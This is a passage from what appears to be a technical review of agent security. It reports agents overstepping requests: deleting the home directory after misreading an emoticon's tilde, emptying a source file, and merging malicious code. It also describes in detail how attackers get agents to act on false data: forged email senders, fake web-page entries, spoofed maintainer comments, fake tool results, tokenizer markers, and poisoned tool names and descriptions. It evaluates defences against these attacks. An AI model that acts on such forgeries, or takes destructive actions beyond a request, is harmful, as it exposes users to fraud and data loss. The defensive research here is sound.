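If the models had missed the reference answer 15% of the time without emoticons, the emoticons would account for 23.6 percentage points of the miss rate, and the models' difficulty with vague requests would account for the rest. The real figure could be lower or higher than 15%. GPT-5.1's check of the reference answers reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it, because other answers may also be correct.

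The individual examples are still convincing, since a piece of an emoticon in a command can only have come from the emoticon. Counting the commands that contain such a piece in the answers already collected would give a conservative minimum for the effect. The count would miss cases where the model turned the tilde into the full path of the home directory. Running each prompt with and without its emoticon would show how much difference the emoticon makes. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison, testing agents on pairs of prompts that differed in a single passage.

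### Conversation history, agent frameworks and prompts

The paper reports that conversation history reduces confusion. It gives confusion rates of 43.2% to 49.1% for single messages, 27.1% to 31.6% for conversations with an unrelated history, and 22.4% to 26.2% for conversations that had already involved the sign's technical meaning. But these figures look like shares of each model's confused answers, because they add up to about 100% across the three groups. Such shares would show a difference in risk only if the groups contained similar numbers of tests.

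The same problem affects the finding that file deletion is the most error-prone scenario. Its figures, 14.8% to 18.6%, are less than half the overall average, which is impossible for the highest rate among the 21 scenarios. They too must be shares, and a scenario with more test cases would have a larger share even if it was no riskier than the others.

If history does help, the authors suggest that this is because a model that has seen the technical use of a sign notices more easily when the user means something else. Another possible reason is that longer conversations name the object more often. Neither is dependable. In the Docker example, three models tried to remove an image named after the emoticon, even though the previous turn had identified the intended image. *EMODIS* (Huang, Yu et al., 2026) found a similar weakness with ambiguous emoji. Even the strongest models tested often confused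 two meanings when only subtle context separated them.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether agent software corrects the error by giving agents built on GPT-4.1-mini 105 prompts that had already confused that model. The LangChain agent still went wrong on 80 of them, and the CAMEL agent on 71. They say that agents may amplify the threat, but this test shows only that the error often persists. Some of the drop from 105 may be chance, because a model that fails once on a prompt can succeed on the next run. The LangChain agent was also minimal, with a single line of instructions.

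One CAMEL answer shows why extra reasoning may not help. The agent made the asterisk from `*(★ω★)` part of the directory name, then explained that recursive deletion was necessary in case the files matching the resulting pattern included directories. This explanation was reasonable for the command the agent had written, but the user had never asked for a pattern.

Changes to the prompt made almost no difference either. On a sample of 210 prompts, the six models averaged a 42.0% confusion rate with the basic prompt. Asking them to think step by step gave 42.2%, and ReAct, a method that separates reasoning from action, gave 41.6%. Warning them that the user often types emoticons, which they shouldn't mistake for code, also gave 41.6%. The warning lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 39.1% to 35.2% but raised GLM-4.6's from 49.0% to 52.6%.

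The researchers added the emoticon warning to the basic prompt, which called for minimal answers, preferably code, with no explanations or extra text. Those instructions would discourage a model from asking what the user meant, so the results are little evidence of the effect of a prompt with an instruction to stop and ask.

### Newer models

All six models date from 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the emoticon test on later ones. The closest evidence is from *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which gave newer agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, innocent coding tasks with small gaps or ambiguities in the wording. The agents completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the harm the benchmark tested for.

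In one task, the user wanted a script that would append one file to another without adding the same content again on a second run. The agent prevented the duplication by emptying the source file. The 150 tasks were selected from cases where weaker agents had already caused harm, so the rate overstates the danger in everyday work. But it does show that stronger models still fill gaps in a request with destructive choices.

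Agents can also misread tone expressed in words. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes computer-using agents that treated emphatic phrases such as "truly permanent" as technical requirements. To enforce a simple setting, the agents edited the files that run when a user logs in and added background processes. Neither study shows whether a current model would still read a tilde meant to sound friendly as a home directory.

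### Whether an attacker could use it

The messages in the main experiments aren't meant as attacks, so these failures are accidents. Jiang and colleagues infer from them that attackers could disguise a dangerous instruction as casual punctuation and get it past a filter, but they didn't test this.

The inference is plausible, but the attack is limited because the emoticon has to reach the model next to a request that the agent will carry out, and someone who can write that request usually has more direct options. The emoticon does help hide the attack. A person reviewing a bug report is unlikely to object to a smile at the end of a line, and a filter that looks for instructions won't find any. The paper also notes that models produce emoticons themselves, so one agent's message could in principle confuse another agent without any attacker.

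### Asking, restating and using typed fields

The researchers suggest that developers could build agents to ask for clarification when a symbol is ambiguous. They attribute the better scores of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder largely to this habit, but their counts support that only in part. Claude asked 389 times, in about 2% of its answers. If it had got all of those answers wrong instead, its confusion ratio would have been 36.3%, still below the average. The other five models asked only 97 times in total, which is too few to explain Qwen's result.

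The counts may be too low, however. The labelling software looked for questions only in answers that contained no valid code, and Bash accepts many ordinary English sentences as valid syntax, so the software may have labelled some questions as commands.

Qu and colleagues offer better evidence for having agents ask before continuing, although their test didn't involve emoticons. They measured how often coding agents took actions outside the scope of an innocent request. The rate was 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands, a framework that asks before continuing, and 5.4% to 27.7% in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the framework. The frameworks also differ in other ways, and an agent that stops often has fewer chances to act outside the request.

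A model can ask what the user meant only if it notices the ambiguity, and most of the confused answers show no sign that it did. A fixed rule in the agent's software can catch some of these cases. The software would stop and ask the user before running any command that deletes or overwrites something and contains a wildcard or path symbol from the user's last message. This would catch the tilde, but it would also interrupt a user who did want to delete `*.log`. People who see too many of these questions start approving commands without reading them, and when an agent works overnight, nobody is there to answer.

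**Restating the resolved target** shows the user what they are approving. Before a destructive action, the software works out what the command would affect and displays it, such as the full path of the home directory and the number of files in it. The software must do this itself because a summary written by the model may repeat the mistake, as the CAMEL explanation did.

For databases, the equivalent is a count of the rows that a deletion would remove. The count would expose cases where the model turned part of an emoticon into a comment marker, cutting off the condition that limited the deletion. Configuration files are harder, because a misplaced symbol may have no effect until the next deployment. Jiang and colleagues did not test any form of restatement and mention confirmation only as future work, so the argument for it is based on how the errors arise rather than on a measured success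 rate.

**Taking the target from a typed field** makes the mistake less likely. If a deletion tool accepts only the ID of a directory that the agent created during the current task, a tilde isn't a possible value. A field that accepts any text as a path is weaker, but it still helps if the tool passes the text to the operating system without a shell. The operating system then treats the tilde as a literal file name, and the tool returns an error if no such file exists.

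The accounts assistant already has some of this protection, since no part of an emoticon is a valid account number. A coding agent has less, because its users want it to write commands that nobody planned for, although a typed execution plan can restrict some of them. Typed fields also can't correct a wrong choice among valid values. If the emoticon leads the model to select the wrong directory from the list, the directory's ID will still be valid and the deletion will go ahead.

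## Keeping attackers' text out of the structure of tool results

Punctuation also organises the data that an agent reads. When the accounts assistant searches the inbox, the mail service returns a record with separate fields for the message ID, sender, subject and body. The agent's software serialises the record (writes it out as one string, usually in JSON) and adds it to the model's context. In that string, only delimiters separate the sender's address, which the mail service supplied, from the body, which a stranger may have written.

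For a program, the delimiters are enough. If the body contains a quotation mark, the software escapes it by putting a backslash in front, which marks it as part of the text. Any correct parser can then recover the original record. If $S$ is the serialiser and $P$ the parser,

$$P(S(r)) = r$$

for every record $r$, whatever a stranger put in the body. The model only infers where the body ends, so it offers no such guarantee. Agent data injection, which Choi and colleagues published in July 2026, exploits this difference.

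### One email that looks like two

Suppose a stranger emails the company about an invoice. Partway through the body, the stranger includes text that looks like the end of one email record and the start of another. The fake record lists Norvik's usual address as the sender and contains a notice of a new bank account.

| | The mail program's reading | The model's reading, if the attack works |
|---|---|---|
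| Number of messages | One | Two |
| Sender | The stranger | The stranger, then Norvik |
| Source of the new account number | The stranger | Norvik |

The mail service recorded the right sender and the software escaped the body correctly, so neither has a bug to fix. An employee who opened the inbox would see one odd email, but the assistant may see an ordinary message from a known supplier and pay the new account, as it would if Norvik really had changed banks.

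In demonstrations by Choi and colleagues, ChatGPT and Claude, both connected to email, named the forged sender when the user asked who had sent a message. Claude Code, connected to Slack, attributed an ordinary member's post to the channel's administrator. The demonstrations ended with these false attributions, and no money was transferred.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker in the paper can write text that the agent will later fetch, such as an email, a product review or a comment. The attacker can't change the agent, its tools, the system prompt or the user's request, and none of the tools or online services are malicious.

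The attacker has to know how the agent lays out its data. If the software runs on the user's own machine, the attacker can learn this by reading the source code or watching the output. Some formats exist only on the provider's servers, and the researchers extracted those by jailbreaking the model (getting it to break its own rules). Choi told The Hacker News that this worked on GPT, Claude and Gemini, though the effort varied. He added that a company's small and large models tend to share a format, so an attacker can get it from whichever is easier to break. Developers shouldn't count on the format staying secret.

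An imperfect imitation can also work. SQL injection is deterministic delimiter injection because it needs the database's exact delimiter. Choi and colleagues call their technique probabilistic delimiter injection because it uses characters that a parser treats as text but a model may treat as a boundary. With JSON data, GPT-5.2 accepted the forgery in 41.8% of attacks that used escaped quotation marks and 38.8% of those that used an unrelated symbol instead. Exactness mattered more for lists of web page elements, where attacks with the real delimiters succeeded every time and those with imitations succeeded between 20.0% and 53.3% of the time.

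For JSON, whether the fake record was complete mattered more than which characters the attacker used. Attacks with a complete fake record succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time across six models, but attacks with stray fake fields that didn't form a valid record succeeded only 11.8% to 20.0% of the time.

A related study by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, suggests why. They studied the tags that tell a model whether text comes from the user, a tool or its own earlier reasoning. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on identical text inside different tags, so the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. When they wrapped a whole conversation in user tags, the probe still rated the passages that sounded like gpt-oss-20b's own reasoning as 85% reasoning and only 2% user text. The model was evidently relying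 on style more than on the tag. The experiment tested tags that mark speakers, not JSON fields, but if models handle fields the same way, they will treat a passage that looks enough like an email record as one even if its quotation marks are wrong.

### A wrong click, a forged author and a forged check

A web agent's software usually numbers each button, link and piece of text on a page and sends the model the numbered list. It keeps a private map from each number to the real element. The model replies with an action and a number, and the software uses the map to perform that action on the matching element.

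In the first demonstration by Choi and colleagues, a product review contained text that looked like another list entry, for a "Read More" button with the same number as the real "Buy Now" button. The user had asked for a summary of the reviews. The model chose "Read More" to load the rest, and the software looked up that number in the map, which the attacker had not changed, and clicked "Buy Now".

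The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. All three assign numbers to elements in order, so an attacker can predict the number of a given button. Antigravity also lists screen coordinates, which the researchers could forge too. The attack failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives elements random identifiers.

In the second demonstration, an attacker forged a comment from a project's maintainer. A developer asked a coding agent to apply the fix that the maintainer had suggested on GitHub. The agents generally checked who wrote each comment and refused commands from strangers. But when a stranger's comment included text that looked like a separate comment from the maintainer, the agent ran the stranger's command on the developer's computer. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI were all vulnerable.

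The third demonstration faked a tool call the agent had never made. The same three coding agents were asked to review a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code, and merge it if it looked good. An agent normally reads the description, then calls a tool to fetch the code. Here the description imitated that call and a result showing a harmless change. The model treated the code as already fetched, approved the harmless version and merged the real one, which was malicious. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt injection, lists fake tool results like this under "structural spoofing". This forgery is more flexible than the other two because an attacker can make up any tool result, including a passed security check.

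Most of these products asked the user for approval before acting, but the approval prompts either left out which element the agent would click or repeated the forged facts as the reason for the action.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, and Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper appeared. Choi told The Hacker News that the three companies had confirmed the attack was valid but that his team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned". The outlet found no public report of anyone using the attack outside research.

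### How often the forgery succeeds

To measure the misreading by itself, Choi and colleagues gave models a tool result and a simple question, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events a calendar held. An attack succeeded if the model returned the attacker's data. They used 112 JSON test cases, mostly from real Google and GitHub data, and 45 synthetic web page lists.

| Model | JSON | Web page list |
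|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The web percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 attacks. Fifteen attacks are enough to show a serious weakness but too few to rank models with similar rates. All six models are at least a generation old, and current models may have different rates.

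The researchers then tested complete agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office, a bank, a Slack workspace and a travel service. They added 108 data injections to its 935 injected instructions and ran all the tests on GPT-5.2.

| Defence | How it works | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | The model's own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | A classifier screens incoming text for injected orders | 50.0% |
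| AlignmentCheck | A second model judges whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | One model plans and others carry out the steps | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Software adds an unpredictable suffix to each field name | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | The planning model never sees untrusted text, and another model extracts values from it | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal mode | Adds rules on where values from each source may go | 23.1% |
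| Progent | Rules restrict tools and their arguments | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | Also tracks indirect influence between values | 0% |

In strict mode, CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 86.5% with no added defence. CaMeL relies on provenance labels, which record outside the model where each value came from. Its normal mode did hardly better than having no policies because a bug dropped the labels when the second model extracted a value. Random field names and Progent reduced ordinary task completion much less, to 83.3% and 81.4% respectively.

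### Why filters for orders miss false facts

Prompt Guard 2 caught 326 of the 935 injected orders and none of the 108 data injections. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) helps explain why it missed all the data injections. It found that the classifier's score depends mainly on how harmful the text sounds, and that a harmlessly worded order injected into a document scored 0.005 out of 1. A data injection such as a forged sender line sounds at least as harmless as that order.

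Other detectors miss false facts. DataSentinel, for example, plants an instruction and flags incoming text that makes a model stop following it. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) points out that a false claim contains no instruction, so nothing in it would make the model stop following the planted one.

Making a detector more sensitive also makes it flag more harmless text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that detectors at their default settings raised false alarms on a fifth of harmless tool outputs. One of them, PIGuard, gave its maximum score to a message confirming a password update. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the detectors missed almost every injected output from AgentDojo, even though those outputs contained orders, which the detectors were built to find.

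AlignmentCheck has a different problem, because a data injection leaves the user's task unchanged. In tests by Choi and colleagues, it allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a person. Only one of those referrals identified the injected data as the cause, so the reviewer would usually have checked the wrong thing.

Attackers don't always need to forge structure to get a model to accept a false fact. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that generate compliance documents and found that text calling some information wrong and supplying a replacement succeeded nearly every time on most models, and nearly half the time on Claude Sonnet. But the forensic paper also cites a study by Thornton (2026) in which planted comments saying that code had already passed an audit made no significant difference to eight code-review models. Those models could still read and assess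 the code themselves. In the forged pull request, the model acted as if it had already read the code, which may be why that forgery worked. Nobody seems to have compared these two attacks in one experiment.

### Escaping and removing delimiters

The systems that failed already used ordinary escaping. The JSON attacks used escaped quotation marks by default, and the models treated these marks as boundaries despite the backslashes.

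A stricter option is to delete every character that could pass for a delimiter. Choi and colleagues found that this lowered attack success to at most 3.0% on JSON and 26.7% on web page lists. It also lowered accuracy on harmless JSON questions from 81.2–84.8% to 67.9–72.3%, because links and file paths contain the same characters.

A third kind of escaping happens in the tokeniser. Special markers show the model where a message or tool result begins and ends, and each marker usually has its own reserved token. If an attacker types a marker's characters in an email, the tokeniser can turn them into either the reserved token or a series of ordinary tokens. The two look identical in a log, and whoever runs the model decides which the model receives.

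Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, measured how much this choice matters on open-weight models. They put an injected order inside forged markers in a tool result and kept the characters the same under both encodings. Because ordinary encoding also lengthens the input, they ran a control that added the same number of tokens elsewhere. The control changed the attack's success rate by at most 1.7 percentage points, so the extra length doesn't explain why ordinary encoding weakened the attack.

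| Model | Reserved tokens | Ordinary tokens | Ordinary tokens, after the attacker searches for better spellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 81.2% |

These figures are for instructions to use a harmful tool, and the last column comes from a separate set of test cases. Qwen3-8B recognised the forged markers from their spelling, often by reasoning about them. When its reasoning was switched off, ordinary encoding reduced the attack success rate to 35.8%.

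In the last column, an attacker who tried 115 to 133 alternative spellings per model recovered most of the lost success, usually by substituting ordinary tokens that the model represents similarly. Ordinary encoding is still worth having because it adds little overhead and defeats the simplest version of the attack, but developers have to check that it covers the right markers. The standard option in Hugging Face's tokenisers applies only to tokens that a configuration file declares as special. Among the 400 most-downloaded chat models, Zhan and colleagues found 255 whose files left out markers for tool calls or tool results, which is where untrusted text reaches an agent.

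The tests covered injected instructions but not false facts. A forged email record inside a tool result doesn't need any of these markers, so the tokeniser can't block it. The forged pull request did imitate the markers, so this kind of escaping might help in that case.

### Names and numbers that an attacker can't predict

Atlas withstood the click attack because the software gives each button a fresh random code, which a review written beforehand can't contain. Six characters drawn from lower-case letters and digits allow $36^6$, or about 2.2 billion, codes. For JSON, the software can add a random suffix to every field name and tell the model to trust only fields that have it.

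Choi and colleagues found that when the attacker guessed the random code wrong or didn't guess, attacks succeeded 0% of the time on web page lists and at most 3.0% of the time on JSON. When the researchers gave the attacker the right code, the two formats differed, and attacks on web page lists succeeded 60.0% to 100.0% of the time. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 73.3%, more than double its rate with no defence, perhaps because a matching code makes an entry look more genuine.

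On JSON, the attack failed almost every time even when it used the right suffix, so the suffix's secrecy can't be what protected the models. The instruction to check suffixes may have made them more careful about records in general, and the web tests had no such instruction. Testing the instruction without any suffixes would show how much it contributes, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

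In complete agents, 28.7% of attacks still worked. Most of these added an item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a false transaction in a history the user wanted totalled. The agent counted the false item even though its field names had the wrong suffix. If an employee asked the accounts assistant how much the company owed Norvik, a forged invoice could get into the total in the same way.

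The software should also generate new codes for every tool result, because an agent that repeats a code in a public reply reveals it. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, which applies the same idea to the whole prompt by varying the separators around untrusted text and the order in which it assembles the prompt. That can protect the outer boundary of a tool result, but it doesn't separate fields inside it, such as the sender and the body. Free-form formats such as Markdown have no field names to randomise.

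### Training models to respect structure

Providers already train models to follow instructions from the user and ignore instructions in tool results. With no added defence, GPT-5.2 followed only 0.2% of the injected instructions in AgentDojo.

But this training relies on boundaries that are too coarse to stop data injections. *SecPO* (2026), a training method, puts untrusted data in its own message role and assumes that the data can't escape that role, though it concedes that fake delimiters can still mislead the model. Even a model that respected roles perfectly could confuse an email's sender address with its body, because both arrive in the same role. Choi and colleagues suggest training models to distinguish trusted from untrusted fields within a tool result, but didn't train one.

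### A separate channel for metadata

Another approach is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions. The web agent in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) receives each page with the untrusted parts masked. If it needs information from a masked review, it sends a question to an isolated model. That model can answer only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list, so its answer can't contain a fake button. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) similarly replaces untrusted text on a page with variable names and leaves trusted buttons readable.

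A restricted answer can still be wrong. CaMeL without policies also uses an isolated model to extract values, and a quarter of the data injections succeeded against it because forged delimiters misled that model. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) has the same weakness, since it uses a language model to pick out the data the agent expects. Extracting an email's sender doesn't require a model, because ordinary code can read the field before the software serialises the record.

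*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) lets the model see untrusted text, but only one page element at a time. The model decides what to do with that element, and code attaches the decision to it. An attacker can therefore write anything in a review about a "Read More" button but can't direct a click to "Buy Now", because the model never specifies an element's number. The model also receives a log of the steps decided so far, without the text of the other elements.

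On 1,091 real web pages with injected attacks, 12.8% of attacks got past this planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional one. The attacks that got past it could at most produce a request for the user's consent. The isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks. Iqbal's system treats whatever a site's own server delivers as trusted. That probably includes customer reviews stored by the shop, so the system may not label a malicious review as untrusted, though the separation between elements should still apply to the review.

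### Looking up the facts again

Code can also check a fact after the model has relied on it. Suppose the assistant wants to use a new account number $v$ that it believes came from sender $s$. The software requires it to give the ID of the message, $m$, then fetches that message from the mail service again and continues only if

$$\text{sender}(m) = s \quad \text{and} \quad v \in \text{body}(m)$$

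If the model gives the ID of the stranger's email, the sender doesn't match. An ID that the stranger made up doesn't belong to any message. The stranger might know the ID of a real message from Norvik, but that message doesn't contain the new account number.

This check can fail when people quote each other's emails. If someone at Norvik replies to the stranger's message and copies in the company, the reply comes from the right sender but contains the false number in the quoted text. Payments should therefore use the account in the company's payee records, and an employee should confirm any change by calling the supplier on a known phone number.

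Similar lookups would catch the three demonstrated forgeries. A web agent can require the model to give a button's label along with its number, and stop if the model writes "Read More" for a button that the map lists as "Buy Now". A coding agent can look up a comment's author on GitHub. Before a merge, it can check its own log of tool calls to see whether it ever fetched the code. These checks are ordinary programming, but Choi and colleagues didn't test them, so there are no success rates to compare.

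*SPILLWAY* is the closest system that has been tested. It copies senders, recipients and similar identities from tool results before the software turns those results into text. When the agent proposes to send something or make a payment, code checks that the destination came from the user's request or from one of the copied fields. It refuses a destination that also appears in free text, with some exceptions for tasks where the user has delegated the choice. A local model can reconsider some refusals. Across three models and four sets of AgentDojo tasks, the benchmark's standard attack never redirected an action, and the defence added less than half a second per task.

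Those attacks used injected instructions, but the check should also stop the payment in the Norvik example, because the new account number appears only in the body of an email. The check doesn't prevent false answers. If the employee only asks who sent the message, the assistant can still wrongly name Norvik, because the reply has no destination for the code to check.

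## Making sure a tool or object is the one its name suggests

An agent can read every field of an email correctly and still send its next request to the wrong program. The model chooses a tool from a name and a description, but its tool call contains only the name and the arguments. The executor looks up the name in a table and runs whatever code it finds there. For a request $q$ and tools with names $n_i$ and descriptions $d_i$, the two steps are roughly

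$$n^* = \arg\max_{n_i} P(n_i \mid q, (n_1, d_1), \dots, (n_k, d_k)) \qquad \text{result} = \text{code}[n^*](x)$$

where $x$ stands for the arguments. The descriptions affect only the choice, the code affects only the result, and nothing in the call makes them match.

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Anyone can run an MCP server, which lists the tools it offers. The agent's software copies the tools' names and descriptions into the system prompt, so a stranger's description of a tool appears next to the developer's instructions.

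### Names that are nearly or exactly the same

In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 2,000 attack instances of 12 types. They collected 304 working tools from a public platform, altered copies of them to make 405 attack tools, and ran the tools through MCP instead of simulating their output. Attacks succeeded 40.35% of the time on average.

In the name-collision test, the attack tool had a legitimate tool's name plus a short suffix, such as a version number. This had the lowest success rate of the 12 types, 14.62%. But models probably chose the copy more often than that, because the attack needed two steps. The model had to call the copy and then obey an instruction in the fake error message that came back:

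$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{calls the copy}) \times P(\text{obeys} \mid \text{calls the copy})$$

Fake error messages worked 39.21% of the time in a separate test. If that rate also applied here, models called the copy in about 37% of trials. This estimate is rough because the two tests used different trials. The attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-5, but GPT-5 obeyed fake errors only 1.31% of the time, so the 0% is almost no evidence of which tool it chose.

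In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared two identical tools whose names ended in 1 and 2, and found that models selected them at very different rates. The team suspects that models treat the numbers as a ranking.

Attacks succeed even more often when the attacker can take over a tool's exact name. WebMCP is a new protocol that lets a web page offer tools to a visiting agent. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) assumed that the attacker controlled a third-party script on the page, such as an advertising component. When the script registered a tool under a legitimate tool's name before the real one loaded, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash called the attacker's tool every time. Removing the real tool and registering a replacement worked 94% of the time.

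The models had no way to notice, because the real tool was no longer on their list. Both attacks also worked every time on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a better model is unlikely to solve the problem. The researchers used a software imitation of WebMCP, so browsers with their own version may behave differently.

### Descriptions written to win the choice

A tool with an unrelated name can still attract calls if its description is more appealing. Sneh and colleagues consider a provider in a tool marketplace who wants more calls than its competitors. In their method, one model proposes a name and description, the researchers measure how often an agent picks the tool across 100 user queries, and the first model uses that score to try again. They repeated this for up to ten rounds on tools for ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and email validation. Each task had five suitable tools,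 so an agent with no preference would choose each one 20% of the time.

They compared this with adding the same sales text to every target's description. The text claimed that the tool was the most effective one, that OpenAI trusted it and that over 100,000 people used it. As a defence, they had the agent's model rewrite all the descriptions in neutral language.

| Model | No attack | Optimised name and description | Fixed sales text | Optimised, after neutral rewriting | Fixed, after neutral rewriting |
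|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 48.6% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% | 30.1% | 21.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% | 63.3% | 37.5% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% | 32.7% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% | 27.2% | 20.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 32.7% |

The fixed text beat the optimised version on five of the six models, so the attack takes very little skill. Neutral rewriting worked better against the fixed text than against the optimised version. One likely reason is that the rewriting changed only the descriptions and left the optimised names in place.

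The optimised figures are slightly inflated because they use the best of the ten rounds, but chance can't explain a rise from 20% to 81.6%. They measure unfair selection, not harm, since all five tools could do the job.

Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, gave the chosen tool something harmful to do. It asked for the user's personal details, which the system prompt had marked as private. To make the tool attractive, a model wrote batches of names, descriptions and parameter lists, and the software kept the versions with the highest scores on

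$$V = p + \lambda(p - p_{\text{parent}})$$

where $p$ is the share of queries for which the agent picks this version, $p_{\text{parent}}$ is the share for the version it came from, and $\lambda$ sets how much an improvement counts.

When the attacker knew the agent's field and tools, four models called the malicious tool between 81.4% and 95.6% of the time. Without that knowledge, the rate was still 83.1% for Gemma-3 27B but only 23.1% for GPT-4o-mini. Most of the effect didn't depend on the search, since just asking a model to write attractive metadata produced rates of 72.4% to 90.4% when the attacker knew the field and tools. The agents also completed at least 85% of their tasks when the attacker had that knowledge, so a user would often see nothing wrong.

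Neither of the tested defences helped much. A system prompt rule to reject suspicious tools lowered the success rate of informed attacks by at most 6.6 percentage points. Rewriting the user's request to remove injected text had even less effect on most models, which makes sense because the request contained none of the attacker's text.

GPT-5's results in MCP Security Bench show that an agent can refuse strange instructions from a tool and still choose the wrong tool. When a tool with a promotional description returned a fake error or a message impersonating the user, the attack succeeded in at most 1.25% of trials. When the same kind of tool only requested an unnecessary parameter, the attack succeeded in 86.25%. In each successful trial, GPT-5 must have called the promoted tool, although Zhang and colleagues had left the legitimate one available.

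The read-only flag on a WebMCP tool is only the publisher's claim, though it looks like a technical guarantee. In one test by Lee and colleagues, models called a malicious tool with a businesslike name in 87% of runs when it carried the flag. In their wider test across four scenarios, the flag worked 6% of the time. The lower figure is the better guide, because each model's rate in the smaller test is a multiple of 20%, so each model probably had only a few runs.

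### Tools presented as a required step

An agent may call a malicious tool in addition to a legitimate one if the malicious tool is described as preparing the legitimate tool's input or checking its output.

Li, Cui and colleagues, in *Les Dissonances*, describe a financial news tool that accepts only a stock ticker, such as AAPL for Apple. They added a helper tool described as converting company names into tickers. Agents called it before the news tool, even though the underlying model could supply the tickers without it. A helper in this position receives the user's query and controls what the news tool searches for. In one run, a malicious tool changed Netflix to Nike. Another tool, described as validating stock data, added 10% to the price.

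Li and colleagues' scanner, Chord, automates the attack. For each real tool, GPT-4o writes one malicious tool to run before it and another to run after it. Chord then starts a fresh agent for each of five tasks and records whether the agent calls the malicious tool. Li and colleagues tested 66 tools from LangChain and Llama-Index, two popular kits for building agents. Chord got agents to call a malicious tool before or after 50 of them (75%), collected data in 48 cases (72%) and altered inputs or results in 45 (68%).

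A tool counted as exploitable if the attack succeeded in at least one of five tasks, which raises the percentages. But among the tools that Chord could exploit, the median success rate for a malicious tool placed before the real one was 100%. The researchers chose the 66 tools from a pool of 281 because they were free and fairly easy to set up, so the rate may differ for the rest.

These descriptions are hard to filter because legitimate tools also depend on each other, and their developers also write in capitals that the agent must always use them. Lee and colleagues found that telling the agent to call a malicious tool before a legitimate step worked 78% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 38% on Claude Opus 4.6. Average task completion was still 81%. Agents never called a tool with a neutral name and description. A businesslike name raised the average call rate to 39%, but the paper is inconsistent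 about whether that tool's description also contained a warning.

### Making descriptions match the code

If the agent's developer has a tool's source code, software can compare the code with the tool's description or use the code to write a new description. *Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents* (Dolcetti, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2026) tested several such defences on four small open models with 172 tasks. It also gave the models the code, as some companies do to help an agent choose between internal tools.

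This allowed a new attack called Renaming Tool Poisoning. The attacker adds text to every description, directing the model to a variable in the code where they have put an order to call their own tool. Despite its name, the attack doesn't depend on similar tool names. It worked 74% of the time on Qwen3-8B and at most 2% on the other three models.

Tool obfuscation, a defence designed for this attack, gives the functions and variables in the code meaningless names and keeps a private map back to the originals. This makes it harder for the model to find the variable that the description mentions.

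| Defence | Success of Renaming Tool Poisoning on Qwen3-8B | Cost when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | None |
| Tool obfuscation | 35% | Correct calls by Llama-3.2-3B fell from 66% to 48%; the other models lost nothing |
| Offering only the tool whose text best matches the request | 1% | Correct calls fell by 4 to 21 percentage points |
| Adding a secret tag to each legitimate name | 63%, but software could reject every one of these calls | False alarms on 1% to 3% of calls for three models and 50% for Llama-3.2-3B |
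| Rewriting descriptions from the code | 0% | Llama-3.2-3B fell from 66% to 55%; the others changed by at most 2 points |

Obfuscation doesn't flag anything as an attack, so its drawback is lost accuracy rather than false alarms. It also made a simpler attack, which puts the attacker's instruction directly in the descriptions, more successful on two models. On Granite-3.2-8B, for example, that attack's success rate rose from 12% to 28%.

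False alarms were a problem for the detectors that used another model, one of which flagged 47% of harmless cases. The only one with no false alarms looked for attacks in the user's request and missed every poisoned tool.

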